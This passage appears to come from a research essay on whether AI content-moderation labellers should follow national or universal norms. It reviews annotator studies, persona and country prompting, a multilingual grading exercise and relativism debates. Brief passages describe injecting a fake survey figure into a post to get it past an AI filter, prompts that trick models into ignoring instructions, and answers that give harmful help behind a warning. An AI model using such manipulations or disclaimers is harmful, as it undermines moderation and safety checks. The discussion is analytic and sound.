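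These results are little help in predicting how people would judge the parasite post. The main cross-country comparisons of labels, including CREHate, Multi3Hate and the 21-country study, had no annotators from Thailand or Belgium, and their items were mostly about ethnicity, religion, gender and sexuality.

### Who did the labelling

Three or even five annotators can't represent India. *GENDIS* acknowledges that its small panels don't fully represent their countries. The 21-country study had far more participants, but it guaranteed only three ratings per comment from each region. The three ratings from the Arab region could all come from Egyptians, so the study can't show how Egypt and Qatar differ on a particular comment.

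Online recruitment makes some national differences hard to separate from differences between websites. Lee and colleagues recruited Australians, Britons and South Africans through Prolific, Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Singaporeans through Tictag. Singapore's labels were the most unusual, and Tictag's users may be part of the reason. The website can't explain everything, since Americans and Britons agreed closely despite being recruited through different ones.

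The 21-country study recruited everyone through one platform, but participants' ages still differed by country. About 72 percent of the Vietnamese participants were 30 or younger, compared with 13 percent of the Japanese. Every participant also had to report a high level of English. An Egyptian who reads English easily and rates comments online probably has more in common with a Canadian doing the same work than the average Egyptian has with the average Canadian, which would make countries look more alike than they are. But a fluent reader can still miss the tone of an insult in a second language, which would make countries look more different than they are.

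Agreement between countries also depends on which posts are labeled. Country pairs in CREHate agreed on 80.5 percent of the posts from the older, mostly American collection, and on 76.2 percent of the posts gathered in the four other countries. Datasets that rely on American posts may therefore understate disagreement over what people write elsewhere. Translating English items solves only part of this problem. When Indonesian annotators reviewed test sentences adapted from English for *SEAHateCheck* (2026), they found unnatural word-for-word translations and insults that don't translate. They also disagreed about usage. For example, an ordinary word for "and" sounded too formal to people in Jakarta but not to people in Surabaya.

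### What the evidence implies for the three designs

Separate labellers make the most sense where two countries disagree much more than two panels from the same country would. The United States and India may qualify, at least for memes, and Singapore may for ordinary posts. Britain and Australia don't, on present evidence. A company could use one labeller for countries with similar labels, with local versions only for the topics they disagree on.

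Large differences within countries are a reason to use a pluralistic model, but they also make country a less useful input to it. A person's concern for others, or how they weigh free speech against harm, may predict their labels better than their country does. But a platform would have to ask users about their values or infer them from behaviour, and keeping those records could be as risky as keeping records of annotators' labels.

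A neutral standard is easiest to defend for explicit threats and calls to punish a whole group, because most people in very different countries want the platform to act on them. Its critics have a stronger case for content about transgender people, and perhaps about kings, because a platform that applies one rule everywhere could go against what most people in a country want.

A company unsure which of these situations it faces could recruit two panels of five in each country and have every panel label the same posts. If panels from the same country agreed on 80 percent of posts and panels from different countries on 79 percent, using separate labellers for each country would add almost nothing. If the figures were 90 and 70 percent, a single label would override real national differences. With 500 posts and fifty countries, the test would take 250,000 judgments and cost about $75,000 at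 the earlier guess of one judgment a minute and $18 an hour. The company should also compare agreement by topic, because even a large disagreement about kings would barely change the average if only a few of the 500 posts mentioned them.

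## Whether one model can apply norms other than its default

A company that finds real differences between two countries can build a labeller for each, or it can keep one model and use country conditioning, which means adding the country's name to the prompt. Conditioning takes almost no effort, but it helps only if the model's labels move towards those that people in that country would give, and by roughly the right amount. To check this, the company first has to know how the model labels posts when the prompt names no country.

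### Early signs of a Western default

In 2023, CREHate found that models matched American, British and Australian labels better than Singaporean and South African ones. In 2024, Multi3Hate found that models that can read images matched American labels most closely. Few companies would now choose any of those models for a new pipeline.

A model can match American labels more closely without applying American norms. The Americans in CREHate agreed with one another more than the Singaporeans did. A majority label is easier to predict when annotators agree, so even a model with no national leaning would probably match the American panel better. Most of CREHate's posts also came from a mainly North American collection, and the models may have understood American slang better than Singlish.

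### Whom open models match

More recent evidence concerns demographic groups, not countries. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with 971 people who had made 43,402 judgments in English. The participants had rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were, all on a five-point scale, and had given their gender, age, race and education.

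For each text, the team took the probability that a model assigned to each of the five ratings and compared these with the shares of a group's annotators who chose each rating. The distance between the two is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves:

*D* = |*P*₁ − *Q*₁| + |*P*₂ − *Q*₂| + |*P*₃ − *Q*₃| + |*P*₄ − *Q*₄|

Here *P*ₖ is the model's probability of a rating of *k* or lower, and *Q*ₖ is the share of the group that rated the text *k* or lower. The largest possible distance is 4, so the score is *s* = 1 − *D*/4. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the model puts all its probability at one end of the scale and everyone in the group chose the other end.

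For example, four men and four women rated a comment that hoped for an end to laws on what women can do with their bodies. Two of the men chose 2 and two chose 3. Two of the women chose 1 ("not offensive at all"), one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups have the same average, so comparing averages would miss the difference. With no profile in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B put most of its probability on 3 and 4, which gave it a score of 0.76 for the men and 0.64 for the women. Its score for the men rose to 0.91 when it was told to answer as a man. When told to answer as a woman, it put 84 percent on "not offensive at all" and its score for the women rose slightly to 0.67, although this answer leaves out the women who objected.

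Without profiles, most of the models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. Eleven of the 23 were base models, trained only to continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests as a chatbot does. The gap between White and Black annotators averaged 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 amounts to moving about 19 percent of the probability by one step on the scale. Every model also matched annotators with a college degree better than those with less education or a graduate degree. The models matched men and women almost equally well.

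Having few annotators per text can lower a group's score for purely statistical reasons. When Occhipinti and colleagues compared groups with equal numbers of annotators, the gaps between racial groups shrank, but the groups ranked in the same order for the instruction-tuned models and most of the base models.

### The case that group hardly matters

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, partly from the same ratings of comments and emails. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label four English datasets with three prompts each. How much the human annotators disagreed about a text was by far the best predictor of whether a model's label matched a given annotator's. The annotator's gender, race and education made little difference, and the groups that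 the models matched more often changed from one dataset to another. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but less on one of the two toxicity datasets. Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label data with these models needn't worry much about under-representing particular groups.

The result is partly arithmetic, because a model's label can match all ten annotators on a post when they agree but only five when they split evenly. Disagreement among annotators would therefore predict lower agreement with a model even if the model had a strong bias. Brown and colleagues also combined Black, Asian and all other annotators into one "non-white" group, which can hide differences among them.

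They are right that the gaps are small, though. The estimated chance of agreement was between 46 and 55 percent for every group, and Occhipinti and colleagues didn't find large gaps either. Both teams found a lean towards White annotators on the two datasets they had in common. They differ mainly over how much it matters. For a single post, knowing that people disagree about it is more useful than knowing an annotator's race. But a platform that labels millions of posts would repeat the same small lean each time.

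### Naming a group in the prompt

One way to try to correct a model that leans towards one group is to name another group in the prompt. Occhipinti and colleagues told each model to judge as a member of a particular group, such as a Black annotator or a Black woman, and scored it against that group's ratings. Of the twelve instruction-tuned models, five improved on average, two stayed the same and five got worse.

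The effects on some groups were larger than these averages. The profiles moved instruction-tuned models closer to White annotators and men, and further from Black and Asian annotators and women. The score fell most on offensiveness, by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women. With these models, a company that added "judge as a Black woman" to its prompt to correct a bias would usually have made the bias worse. The results for education were mixed, since the high school profile helped and the graduate degree profile hurt.

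The table shows why, using average offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Group's difference from all annotators | Change in instruction-tuned models' ratings with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost the same as everyone else did, but the models gave higher ratings when told to judge as a woman. When the models were told to judge as a Black person, their ratings moved in the right direction, but by about 1.5 times the real difference. This change lowered the score, so the models' ratings were probably about high enough without the profile. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile triggers a stereotype of the group as easily offended.

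GPT-3.5, a much older model, behaved similarly. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) had it label posts from CREHate under assumed identities. As a man, it labelled 46 percent of the posts hateful, compared with 58 percent as a non-binary person. The figure was 56 percent as a White person and 64 percent as a Black person.

Profiles can also improve a model's agreement with a group without reflecting how that group differs from others. The models in the 2026 study rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58 on average), and almost any profile raised their ratings. This brought them closer to every group, but only five of the eleven profiles moved the ratings in the direction that distinguished the profiled group from the rest.

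Among base models, profiles helped every group. Since eleven of the models came in both versions, this is good evidence that something in instruction tuning causes the problem, though it doesn't show which part. Switching to base models wouldn't solve it, because they started 0.077 behind their instruction-tuned versions and gained only 0.014 from profiles. Larger models matched people better overall, but size didn't affect whether profiles helped.

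If country names work in the same way, adding "Thai" to a prompt might make a model stricter about every kind of insult, including those that most Thais would ignore. It might then label the parasite post as most Thais do in the invented figures, without having learned anything about Thai views of the monarchy.

### American and Chinese raters

A comparison of two countries found what looks like the reverse of an American default. For *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026; not the CREHate team) generated 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half American in style and half mainland Chinese, and paired each with a question that called for an opinion. One example is convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality and Chinese people with fresh, reliable meals. Five American and five Chinese raters, all fluent in both cultures, answered on a scale from 1 to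 5, as did six models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from American companies, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones.

The table gives the average distance, in points, between the models' ratings and those of each group.

| Images | From American raters | From Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

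The main cause seems to be that the models avoid low scores. Only 6 to 16 percent of each model's ratings were 1 or 2. Suppose Americans give a convenience-store lunch a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 4. A model that gives it a 3.5 is closer to the Chinese score, so it appears to match Chinese taste. If the two groups swapped scores, the same rating would appear to match American taste.

In the actual ratings, each group preferred images from its own culture to the other's, Americans by 2.2 points and Chinese raters by 0.85. The models' average ratings for American and Chinese images differed by only 0.16 points. Their ratings were therefore closer to those of whichever group liked the images, and their largest errors came where Americans disliked the Chinese images.

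This makes US bias harder to identify, because a general tendency to score high or low can look like a preference for one country's norms. In moderation, a model that flags too much would resemble whichever country is stricter, which for the parasite post is Thailand. A company that measured the model's agreement only on posts that Thais condemn and Belgians accept might wrongly conclude that the model had learned Thai norms.

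### Why personas and examples left the tilt

Lee, Sharma and colleagues tried to correct the bias by telling the models to judge as an American or a Chinese person. This helped somewhat. When the persona matched the culture of the image, the models' average distance from that culture's raters was 0.81, compared with 1.09 when it didn't. Longer persona descriptions and prompts written in Chinese made hardly any difference.

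But the personas did little to make the models use the bottom of the scale. On the 213 items that Americans rated 2 or lower, even the most effective American persona produced ratings that low only 22 to 27 percent of the time. The team also placed each model on a line from −1 (the Chinese consensus) to +1 (the American consensus). On Chinese images, five of the six models stayed on the Chinese side under every persona, while Llama 4 Scout reached +0.13.

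The team then showed the models five images with human ratings, one for each score from 1 to 5. A person given those examples would see that a 1 is a normal answer. The models' share of 1s and 2s on Chinese images was 12.7 percent without the examples and between 10.9 and 12.7 percent with them, while their share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 points. Their average position moved further from the Americans, from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. The results were nearly the same whether the ratings in the examples came from Americans or Chinese.

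Lee, Sharma and colleagues infer that the models have a cultural orientation as well as a reluctance to give low scores, because some of the tilt remained when the models used personas. The evidence is thin, because the personas removed only part of the reluctance, and the rest could produce a tilt without any cultural preference.

American and Chinese models differed by only about 0.1 points over all the images. On Chinese images, all six models came closer to Chinese raters than to American ones, by an average of 0.74 points for the American models and 1.04 for the Chinese models. GLM-5, a Chinese model, matched American raters most closely on American images, so a company can't get a country's norms by buying a model made there.

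These are the newest models in any of the studies here, but the test involved only ten raters and two countries, and its items were matters of taste. So it is weak evidence about how they would apply American or Chinese norms to hate speech.

### Country prompts on hateful posts

Masud and colleagues did use hateful posts, though with models that are now obsolete. They asked GPT-3.5 and Google's Flan-T5-XXL whether posts from CREHate were hateful, with and without an opening sentence naming the country where the post was made. With that sentence, Flan-T5's labels agreed better with annotators from each of CREHate's five countries. GPT-3.5 still agreed more with Americans, Britons and Australians than with South Africans and Singaporeans. Masud and colleagues recommend adding the country to the prompt, since platforms often know where a post comes from.

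The sentence they used told the model where a post came from, but not whose judgment to reproduce. A Singaporean moderator may judge a post from Texas differently than a Texan would, and a model told only that the post comes from Texas has no instruction about which view to take. The sentence was also false for most of the posts, because the team paired every post with each country in turn. For example, they would at some point have presented the joke about trees in Harlem as a statement made in Singapore.

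It is also hard to tell whether Flan-T5 learned anything about national differences. Any two of these countries agreed on most of the posts, so a sentence that made the model more accurate in general would improve its agreement with all five, and agreement with all five did improve. The team mainly compared each country's prompt with a prompt that named no country. Isolating national norms would require checking whether the Singapore prompt matches Singaporeans better than the American prompt does.

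A prompt can easily override a model's reading of a post. In another experiment, Masud and colleagues told the models that some percentage of annotators had labelled a post hateful. They had invented the percentages, but the models' labels tended to follow them. A developer might want to use this, for example by giving the model a real survey result for Thailand. But the labels would then depend largely on the survey, and someone might be able to get a hateful post through the filter by writing a false survey result into it.

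### Training on people's labels

Developers can also train a model on labels from people whose backgrounds they know. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, tested this along with prompting. They describe a person's label as the sum of three parts:

*y* = *c* + *δ* + *ε*

Here *c* is how people in general would judge the text, *δ* is how people with this person's background differ from that on this text, and *ε* is everything particular to the person. Knowing someone's background can help estimate *δ* but not *ε*. Averaging the labels of *n* people shrinks the squared error due to *ε* in proportion to 1/*n*, so if it is 0.20 for one person, it is only 0.01 for the average of twenty. A profile could therefore help estimate what a group thinks even if it barely helps predict what one member thinks.

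The team used three datasets of offensiveness and safety judgments, including one from the researchers who ran the 21-country study. They prompted nine models, among them GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and trained four open ones with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Training used examples, written by Claude Sonnet 5, of reasoning that led to annotators' real labels, and then rewarded the models for predicting individual labels correctly. The team ran each model without a profile, with one, and with one plus an instruction to reason about how the text might strike a person with that profile. In the table, the first row for each dataset gives accuracy averaged over the two labels, so guessing would score 50. The other rows give squared errors, where lower is better.

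| | No profile | Profile | Profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted: accuracy for individuals (%) | 58.7 | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| Prompted: error for groups | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Prompted: error for all annotators together | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Trained: accuracy for individuals (%) | 58.3 | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| Trained: error for groups | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Trained: error for all annotators together | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

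As the equation predicts, profiles barely affected accuracy for individuals but reduced the error for groups. The trained models had lower errors than the prompted ones even without a profile, so training may matter more than the profile. This comparison is rough because the two sets contain different models.

Oddly, profiles helped most in estimating the opinion of all annotators together, where one person's background should matter least. Wang and colleagues explain convincingly that without profiles, the models overestimated agreement. The models estimated that 37 percent of the texts would draw objections from fewer than one person in ten, when only 17 percent did. Profiles brought the figure down to about 26 percent. Answering for many different people seems to make a model's answers more varied, and so closer to the real spread of opinion. That is useful for a pluralistic model, but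 it doesn't require accurate predictions of any particular group's opinions.

This may also explain why profiles did so little for instruction-tuned models in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, whose baseline already spread its probability over five ratings. Wang and colleagues' baseline was easier to beat because they averaged yes-or-no answers, and a model that gets the same input for every annotator tends to repeat the same answer. Their main results are also averages over groups, which can hide losses for some groups.

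Wang and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of groups more directly. Before each answer, the model had to predict whether a person with the given profile would be harsher than most people, more lenient or neither. When given only a profile, the models nearly always chose neither. When they also reasoned about the profile, the prompted models beat chance by less than 4 percentage points at predicting how a group would depart from its usual tendency on a particular text. In one case, a small trained model correctly predicted that a Japanese annotator would object to a post on a historically sensitive subject, even though Japanese annotators were generally more lenient than others. A labeller would need to predict such departures reliably to apply Thai norms to a post about a king.

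### One rubric in ten languages

If a company gives the model a written rule, as under a neutral standard, the model doesn't have to simulate anyone's opinion, but it still has to apply the rule equally well in every language. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of this by government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the European Union. They gave prompts in ten languages to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An unnamed third model and human reviewers then used the same rubric to judge whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

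The automated grader differed from the reviewers on 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi, 8.3 percent in French and 6.7 percent in Korean. It differed on 5 percent or less in English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay.

These figures appear to combine disagreements about acceptability with disagreements about refusals. In French, the grader and the reviewers agreed on acceptability 97 percent of the time and disagreed more often about refusals. The Japanese team published detailed counts for 800 answers to one set of prompts. The grader missed 159 of the 376 refusals that the reviewers counted. It also passed 59 of the 111 answers that they found unacceptable, but it never rejected an answer that they had accepted. The two therefore agreed on acceptability 93 percent of the time even though the grader missed more than half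 of the unacceptable answers, so a company that looked only at the agreement rate would think the grader much safer than it was.

Across all the languages, the most common reason the grader and the human reviewers disagreed was that an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, a user had a named person's lock of hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the hair sample needed. The grader accepted the answer because it was factual and carried a warning, while the human reviewer thought the answer encouraged the test.

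In Farsi, the grader missed refusals that didn't come at the start of an answer. The Farsi reviewer suggests that models often explain themselves first in Farsi because a blunt refusal can seem rude. A rule about refusals that everyone accepts can still fail if the model applying it recognises only the English way of refusing. In Kiswahili, the grader made the opposite error and counted more refusals than the reviewers did. It also rated as unacceptable a Farsi ballad about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition, but accepted the English version, in which the gunslinger had a Western name.

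The figures are a poor guide to which languages can safely be graded automatically. Prompts that tried to trick the models into ignoring their instructions caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that included them, but the Cantonese set had no such prompts. The two models also rarely answered wholly in Cantonese, so the low Cantonese figure reflects many answers in English or Mandarin. Similarly, some of the grader's problems in the Japanese set weren't about Japanese, because some models often answered Japanese prompts in English.

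The human labels have weaknesses too. Most languages had few reviewers, and Farsi had only one. The Japanese reviewers could see the grader's verdict before giving their own, which probably inflated their agreement with it. French and English reviewers disagreed about similar answers on evading copyright enforcement because only one side considered the details usable.

Even with a single rubric, the reviewers sometimes had to choose which country to judge by. The Cantonese team wrote prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test for copyright violations concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the request was legal there and no longer tested for violations.

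### Which kinds of conditioning to use

Profiles are most useful to a company that wants to know how divided people are about a post. The company can run the model with many profiles, have it reason about each one, and average the answers, which gives a better estimate of overall disagreement than a single run. The company shouldn't treat any one answer as the view of the group named in the profile, especially for minority groups and offensive content, where the labels have to come from members of the group.

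Personas can bring a model somewhat closer to a country's raters, but in the one recent test, a handful of rated examples did not. Training on real labels looks more promising for estimating opinion across groups, though Wang and colleagues trained only small models. Where a written rule exists, an automated grader can do a first pass in many languages if people check a sample of the answers it accepts as well as those it rejects.

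None of these studies tests GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 on the case that matters most to a platform, in which the prompt names a country and people in that country have labelled the hateful posts. A company can run that test itself on posts that people in two countries, such as Thailand and Belgium, label differently. It needs equal numbers of posts that only Thais condemn and posts that only Belgians condemn. The model labels every post twice, once with each country's prompt, and the company averages the model's accuracy for the two countries.

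A model that ignores the country will match exactly one of the two majorities on each post, so it will score 50 percent. A model that becomes stricter whenever it sees the word "Thai" will be right for both countries on posts that only the Thai majority condemns and wrong for both on posts that only the other majority condemns, so it will also score 50 percent. Only a model that can tell which posts each country condemns will do better. To find posts on which the majorities really differ, the company could collect 100 labels from each country on each of 500 candidate posts, for a total of 100,000 judgments. At the earlier guess of one judgment a minute and $18 an hour, that would cost about $30,000.

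## Cultural imposition and relativism about harms

A model that passed this test could label the parasite post as most Thais would and then as most Belgians would. Accuracy can't settle whether a company should want that, because it is a moral question. People who worry about cultural imposition object to a company in California deciding what Thais may say about their king, while those who worry about relativism about harms object to labelling a slur acceptable because most local people see nothing wrong with it.

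### The argument against imposition

The case against using a single labeller everywhere has four premises:

1. A model that labels posts from many countries applies one set of norms to all of them.
2. Those norms come mainly from a few countries, where the people who write the rules and choose the training data work.
3. People elsewhere reasonably reject some of these norms and had no say in choosing them.
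4. It is wrong to govern people by norms that they reasonably reject and had no say in.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the best-known defence of the moral part. Gabriel starts from the philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold different moral views. Even someone who had discovered the true morality couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into AI would impose it on those who disagree. With a powerful enough technology, that could become a form of domination. By this argument, it would be wrong to impose American norms on Thailand, for example about kings, even if those norms were correct.

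In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) connect the worry to colonial history. They use the idea of coloniality, which holds that patterns of power created under colonial rule outlast it, so that former colonies still supply labour and resources while Western institutions control what counts as knowledge. They interviewed 22 experts, most of whom work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua, and found this pattern throughout the labelling pipeline. Platforms restrict local researchers' access to posts written by users in these regions. Companies have trained Quechua tools on Bible translations and colonial-era texts, although colonial churches helped suppress indigenous languages. A Quechua linguist who contacted Google said the company proposed unpaid work.

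A Swahili researcher said that Google's Perspective applies an "American scale" to Kenyan posts. Calling someone "dawg" is friendly in the United States but disrespectful in Kenya, and "fat" can be an insult in one place and a compliment in the other.

Other examples have little to do with norms. A common processing step that reduces words to their roots can turn a Tamil word for nipples into the word for "sprout", so the software misses sexual harassment that almost any rule would prohibit. A company could fix that error and pay the linguist properly while still enforcing American norms, or adopt local norms everywhere and still underpay the people who apply them. The coloniality critique is strongest on who has a say and weaker as evidence of how often the norms themselves conflict, which 22 interviews can't measure.

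*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) is a larger, 18-month study of the same four languages from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit. The researchers surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and interviewed 69 people, including moderators and company staff. Elswah worked on both projects and the Internet Society supported both, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

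Researchers found that Meta, X and YouTube apply largely the same policies worldwide, and that many of these policies come from American law and norms. Moderators in North Africa had to approve images that they considered immodest by local standards. Quechua moderators worked from rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some of the offensive terms in the rules were irrelevant in Quechua, and some harmful Quechua posts stayed up because they used terms with no Spanish equivalent.

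Tamil speakers told Elswah and colleagues that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because the American-derived policies didn't list caste as a protected trait. The drafters had probably never needed to think about caste. The omission doesn't look like a clash of values, since hardly anyone in California would defend caste abuse. Adding one word would fix the rule, and the OpenAI category that Zhang and colleagues used already includes caste, but someone has to be in a position to ask for the change. A policy lead at an American company said that the team considered tailoring enforcement to a language only in a crisis or when a government applied pressure. A government could therefore get the company's attention much more easily than a Tamil speaker from an oppressed caste.

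In the survey, about 58 percent of the Tamil respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted their posts, compared with 22 percent of the Swahili respondents. About two thirds of the Tamil speakers who had lost posts believed that the platform wanted to silence their opinions. These are beliefs about removals, though, and the respondents may not be typical because local partner organisations distributed the survey. The published results show that many people feel governed without a say. They don't separate platforms with global rules from platforms with local ones, or show which design those people would prefer.

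### The argument against local labels

The opposite worry also has four premises:

1. A company trains and scores a localized labeller on the judgments of people or institutions in one country.
2. Some of those judgments express prejudice against a group or protect a government from criticism.
3. A model that reproduces these judgments scores as correct, and one that departs from them scores as wrong.
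4. Prejudice and censorship wrong their targets, whatever the rest of the country thinks.

It follows that the labeller will treat some wrongs as correct answers. This differs from ordinary bad law because the labels are used to score models. When a Thai court convicts someone under Article 112, everyone can see that it has applied a statute, and opponents can attack the statute. Once the same judgment is recorded in a dataset as the correct label, a developer whose model calls the parasite post acceptable will count that as an error and train the model not to repeat it.

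CDT's study is evidence for this worry too, because TikTok and several smaller companies adapt their rules to each region. TikTok divided the Middle East and North Africa into three groups of countries. Moderators said they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video if it came from Tunisia. One moderator had instructions to measure visible cleavage in centimetres. In East Africa, TikTok let Kenyans post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed videos of it by Tanzanians. An Indian company banned Tamil-language criticism of Periyar, a philosopher whom many South Indians celebrate, but allowed the same criticism in another Indian language.

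Elswah and colleagues warn that such rules can stop people from challenging local norms. If a platform removes whatever a country's culture disapproves of, it may remove posts in favour of women's rights or LGBTQ+ people. The short-sleeves rule could have this effect, because a woman in the Gulf who wanted to argue that short sleeves are decent might well post a video of herself wearing them. But Elswah and colleagues present the suppression of dissent mostly as a risk. Moderators described the rules to them, and Tamil users suspected that posts about politicians had disappeared for political reasons, but nobody counted how many campaigns or arguments the rules had removed.

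In 2020, critics accused TikTok of suppressing LGBTQ+ content in countries such as Turkey. Chan, Redondo García and colleagues (2023) point out in *Harmonizing Global Voices* that homosexuality is legal there but often stigmatised. If the critics were right, TikTok went further than Turkish criminal law and enforced a social prejudice.

Defenders of local labellers can rightly reply that global rules also contain prejudices and blind spots, as the omission of caste shows. The argument applies as much to an American reference pool as to a Turkish one. But a company with one global rule can admit that the rule is wrong about caste. A company whose stated aim is to match local judgment can't similarly call a popular prejudice a mistake unless it also has a separate standard for judging local views.

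### Why variation doesn't require deference

Philosophers distinguish three relativist claims about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines descriptive relativism as the empirical claim that societies have deep and widespread moral disagreements. Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) defines meta-ethical relativism as the view that no single morality is true or most justified, and normative relativism as the view that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who live by a different morality. People sometimes conflate these claims and conclude that, because norms differ, outsiders must accept each country's labels.

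Disagreement between societies doesn't show that right and wrong differ between them, because one society may be mistaken. Gabriel makes the same point about machine learning, arguing that studying what people do or believe can't establish what anyone ought to do. For example, a survey finding that most people in a town see nothing wrong with a caste slur wouldn't show that the slur does no harm to the people it targets.

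Different labels may not reflect different values. In *Descriptive relativism* (1998), Wong notes that societies may have to apply the same values in different ways because their circumstances differ. A researcher interviewed by Shahid and colleagues said that people used *madoadoa*, the Swahili word for "spots", to spread hatred and violence during the Kenyan election of 2007–08. A labeller that flagged the word in Kenya then, but ignored it elsewhere, would be applying the same value in different circumstances, namely that nobody should incite violence against a group. Relativists answer that different circumstances can't explain every disagreement, and give the moral status of the foetus as an example. The parasite post may be another, since a Thai royalist and a Belgian republican can agree on what it means and who might read it but disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to post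 it.

Even if there is no single true morality, it doesn't follow that outsiders must defer to local norms. Their own morality may require them to interfere, and a relativist has no neutral ground for calling them wrong. An empire whose morality permitted conquest, for example, would be acting rightly by its own standards. The claim that every society must respect the norms of every other is itself a rule for all societies, which is hard to combine with the view that no such rule exists. A person can also favour deference without being a relativist, for instance by thinking that the Thai majority is wrong about the king but that Thais should be the ones to change the law.

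The final premise of the argument against imposition is that it is wrong to govern people by norms that they reasonably reject and had no say in. This premise is meant to hold in both California and Thailand, so a consistent critic of imposition can't be a thorough relativist. It also applies to more people than the critic may have had in mind. The Thammasat students and many women in the Gulf live under norms that they may reasonably reject and had little or no part in choosing. If Californians may not impose their norms on Thais for this reason, a Thai government can't justify imposing its norms on the students merely by being Thai.

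Anthropologists have argued about cultural imposition since before the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 1947 Melville Herskovits wrote a statement criticising the UN's plan for the declaration. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), he argued that "universal human rights" contained Euro-American ideas about the individual and private property and would end up serving imperialism. He wrote in a personal capacity, but the journal *American Anthropologist* published the statement and it came to look like the profession's official position. Herskovits was a cultural relativist who was also committed to the survival of colonised and minority peoples. That commitment makes sense only if destroying such peoples is wrong even when a society approves of it.

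In 1999 the association's members voted for a very different declaration, which gave the association a duty to oppose any society that denies "its own members or others" the chance to realise their humanity. The 2020 statement is an attempt to keep both commitments. It calls human rights inherent in human existence and says that no jurisdiction should impose its interpretation of them on another. It doesn't offer a way to tell when a government's interpretation of a right has become a denial of it, which a labeller would have to decide for the parasite post.

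### Universal rights that leave room for difference

In *The Relative Universality of Human Rights (Revised)*, the political scientist Jack Donnelly (2006) argues that human rights can be universal now without having always been so. He rejects the idea that every culture has a human rights tradition. No society widely accepted equal and inalienable individual rights before the seventeenth century, he says, and medieval Europeans would have considered them an affront to God's order. In his account, these rights emerged in Europe because modern markets and bureaucratic states broke up older communities and exposed individuals to new threats. Markets and states have since spread nearly everywhere, so people nearly everywhere need protection from the same threats. He calls this functional universality.

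Donnelly's account answers part of Herskovits's complaint, since a protection can be useful in Thailand even if Europeans devised it. The account also extends fairly naturally to platforms. Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher Henry Shue, suggests that digital technology may create new standard threats that people are owed protection from. A system that can remove someone's posts without explanation is plausibly such a threat in Tunisia as much as in Texas.

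Donnelly is wary of the rhetoric on both sides. He recalls that dictators in the 1980s regularly appealed to culture to justify abuses, and he complains that the United States appealed to "universal" values in its foreign policy while ignoring international law. This gives anyone choosing labels a reason to ask who is appealing to culture and what they gain from it. A government that cites Thai tradition to defend a law protecting its own head of state deserves more suspicion than Tamil speakers who ask a platform to add caste to its list.

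Donnelly's other evidence is that in May 2006 the six main human rights treaties had an average of 166 parties, a ratification rate of 85 percent. But ratification is weak evidence of what citizens believe, because it is governments that ratify treaties, and they often break them. The treaties also leave enforcement almost entirely to states. Donnelly says that universal rights leave considerable room for national and cultural differences, and his argument does not determine how a platform should label a video about khat.

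Gabriel is initially more sympathetic to local norms. He sees the appeal of aligning AI with the principles of justice that each society endorses for itself, since people would then live under principles they accept. But he argues that this can't be enough, because oppressive practices sometimes have wide support, societies with decent but different principles still come into conflict, and a global technology may be hard to divide by country. He therefore looks for an overlapping consensus across societies and, as Prabhakaran and colleagues later did, turns to human rights.

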